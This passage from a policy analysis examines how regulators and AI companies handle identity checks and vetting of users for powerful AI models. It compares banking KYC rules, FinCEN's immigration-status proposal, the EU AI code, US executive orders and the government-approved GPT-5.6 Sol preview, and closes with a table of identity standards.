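A lawyer warned in a 2026 analysis on Mondaq, a site that republishes legal commentary, that calling a vendor's result "government verified" can overstate what the vendor checked. According to another analysis on Mondaq, the agencies did not require a particular technology and left open how banks should handle foreign and revoked credentials. Both questions matter more to an AI company with users in most countries than to a local American bank.

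An American could open an account at a participating bank with a mobile licence that Anthropic, as of August, would not accept. Anthropic may have had practical reasons, such as the difficulty of supporting many issuers, but US bank regulators don't object to mobile licences in principle.

### Immigration status as a separate question

On 17 November 2026, FinCEN proposed letting banks and some other financial firms ask whether the owners of their business customers have lawful immigration status or permission to work in the United States, if other signs of risk justified it. Biometric Update's *Treasury proposes immigration status checks in financial identity verification* reported that the proposal would not require these questions for every customer, or any automated check of immigration status.

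Firms would also have to stop accepting an Individual Taxpayer Identification Number as an owner's identifying number. The US tax authority gives these numbers to people who need to file taxes but can't get a Social Security number. Non-American owners could still give a passport number or certain other official numbers. FinCEN is taking comments until 19 January 2027, and the current rule applies in the meantime.

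FinCEN suggested that a foreign identity document from an owner living in the United States might be one reason to ask further questions. But the owner may have a green card, and a passport check would have had the same problem under the Commerce Department's June order. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *FinCEN Proposes Changes to the Customer Due Diligence (CDD) Rule* (2026) pointed out that FinCEN had not defined the signs of risk, and that firms asking these questions could face discrimination claims. An AI company that asked everyone with a foreign passport for extra papers would face a similar risk.

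### What AI rules require

The EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to a rule on who may use the most capable AI models. Its examples of safety measures include staged access, such as limiting access to "vetted users" at first. It doesn't define vetting, so a company could plausibly use the term for a photo ID check or for a review of someone's laboratory.

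According to the European Commission, the safety chapter concerns only the few companies with the most advanced models. Companies sign the code voluntarily and can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The Australian law firm Gilbert + Tobin summarised the same example as access for "registered users", a much weaker requirement, since registering may take only an email address.

The code calls for safety measures that withstand attempts to defeat them. If a company relied on ID checks to keep dangerous abilities away from criminals, EU officials could reasonably ask how often forged, stolen and borrowed identities got through. They would have no official threshold for judging the answer.

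Other official texts leave companies even more freedom:

- **US guidance.** In January 2025 NIST published a second draft of guidelines on the misuse of powerful models and invited comments until 15 March, according to NIST's *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025). These are voluntary practices, so they can't oblige a company to check anyone's ID.
- **British guidance.** In February 2025 Britain's AI Security Institute published principles for evaluating safeguards against misuse. It advised developers to state which threats their safeguards address and to gather evidence that they work, but left the choice of safeguards to them.
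- **The White House accord.** On 29 September 2026, leaders of six companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, an internal team to check them, outside audits and board oversight. As summarised in Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, it includes nothing specific on verifying users, though an auditor could examine an ID check as one of a company's controls.

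The US government came closer to a customer-identification rule in cloud computing. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed that companies renting out computing power should identify their foreign customers, much as banks do. The companies would have collected names, addresses, payment details and internet addresses, and formed a reasonable belief about who each customer was. They would also have reported foreign customers who trained large AI models that could be used in cyberattacks.

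The department had not finalised the rule by January 2025, when President Trump revoked the 2023 order that called for the reports on AI training. The customer checks were based on an order that Trump signed in 2021 and left in place. Even if the department finished the rule, it would not cover most people who send questions to Claude or ChatGPT, because it applies to people who rent computers.

The Remote Access Security Act, an export-control bill that the House of Representatives passed in January 2026, would give the Commerce Department a new power, mainly over foreigners' use of advanced chips through the internet. The bill has no test for establishing a remote user's identity, so a cloud company would need further rules, or its own judgement, to decide whether a passport was enough.

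California's main law on advanced AI, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, requires the largest developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, follow it and report serious safety incidents to the state. New York's governor signed a similar law that December. Neither law sets a standard for checking users. But if a company's California plan said that only verified professionals could use a certain model, and the company then let in people who had shown only a driver's licence, the state could hold the company to that commitment.

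### Twenty customers approved by name

President Trump signed the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026) on 2 June 2026, ten days before the Commerce Department restricted Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency decides which models have strong enough cyber abilities to count as "covered frontier models". It gave agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework for these models. Developers could give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing a model to other "trusted partners", and could work with the government to choose those partners.

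The order sets no criteria for choosing a trusted partner and does not require anyone to check the identity of the partner's staff. It lists rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities among the organisations that agencies could help to get cybersecurity tools, which suggests the drafters were thinking of institutions. It also rules out using this part of the order to create a compulsory licence for releasing models.

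Identity documents come up only in the order's section on crime. Trump told the Attorney General to prioritise enforcing several laws, including the one on identity document fraud, against people who use AI to break into computers. That could help punish a hacker who used a forged licence to get access, but it doesn't help a company recognise the forgery.

The White House finalised the framework in August but had not published it by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). It may contain criteria for choosing partners, but neither the public nor the companies left out could see them.

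The government helped to choose customers before the framework existed. On 26 June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol, then its strongest model, to a small group of partners at the government's request. OpenAI had not named them, but the Los Angeles Times put the number at roughly 20 and described them as approved by the Trump administration. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) said, more mildly, that the company had shared the partners' participation with the government. But Quartz (2026) reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff in a memo that the government was approving access "customer by customer", so "approved" seems fair.

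OpenAI complied with the request but objected to making it the "long-term default". It argued that the process kept the best tools from people who needed them, including cyber defenders and partners abroad. Altman's memo said this was not the company's preferred long-term model, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). OpenAI had a commercial interest in a quick release, but its argument doesn't depend on that, because twenty organisations are a tiny fraction of those that defend networks.

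Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of Congress who co-wrote a bill to regulate AI, objected that appointees were deciding company by company who got access. "No law. No process. No oversight," she said in a statement quoted in AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026). She was not discussing photo ID, but her objection shows one advantage of an ID check, which is that applicants know the requirements in advance. OpenAI had made a similar argument for identity checks in April.

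The arrangement lasted less than two weeks. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the administration had cleared a wider launch, and OpenAI released the model to the public on 9 July. A government can investigate 20 organisations by hand for two weeks, but not every business that uses ChatGPT.

The government knew which organisations had access. OpenAI still monitored the 20 customers after they were approved, much as a bank monitors customers it has identified. It used software to check answers as the model wrote them and could withhold dangerous ones. It also reviewed accounts for patterns across conversations, and warned that the safeguards might sometimes block legitimate work.

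Neither the executive order nor the EU code settles whether a photo ID check is enough for a dangerous capability. Officials' decisions in June are better evidence of what they were willing to accept. For both GPT-5.6 Sol and Mythos 5, on the same day, they judged organisations and left each organisation and the AI company to decide which individuals could log in.

The table compares these arrangements with the identity standards and with the older controls on dangerous goods.

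| Regime | What must be established | Accepted evidence | What follows the ID check |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST IAL1 | Identity, with some confidence | One document or account, checked against a reliable source | Notice to the applicant, then a separate standard for logins |
| NIST IAL2 | Identity, with more confidence | Two documents or accounts, or one with a verified signature | Same as IAL1 |
| NIST IAL3 | Identity, with the most confidence | Same as IAL2, in front of an agent, with a biometric sample | Same as IAL1, with the login device normally issued under supervision |
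| EU eIDAS, high level | Identity | Checked evidence and a physical comparison with an authoritative source | Secure logins, which the same level covers |
| US bank accounts | A reasonable belief about the customer's true identity | Government ID, signed credentials or other sources | Risk profile, monitoring and reports of suspicious transactions |
| US pathogen laboratories | Identity, and no legal bar to access | Fingerprints, a questionnaire and an FBI database search | Renewal every three years and notices of arrests |
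| US gun dealers | Identity, and no disqualifying record | Government photo ID | Federal background check before the sale |
| EU explosives ingredients, professional buyers | Identity, trade and intended use | ID and information about the business | Reports of suspicious transactions within 24 hours |
| US DNA suppliers (voluntary guidance) | Identity, and legitimate need if the order looks dangerous | Customer's details, sometimes confirmed by their institution | Screening of each order |
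| EU code for advanced AI | That users are "vetted", if a company chooses this measure | Not defined | Wider access as monitoring allows |
| US order on advanced AI | That an organisation is a "trusted partner" | Not defined in the order | Not defined in the order |
| GPT-5.6 Sol preview | That the government accepts the organisation | No published criteria | OpenAI's monitoring of requests and accounts |
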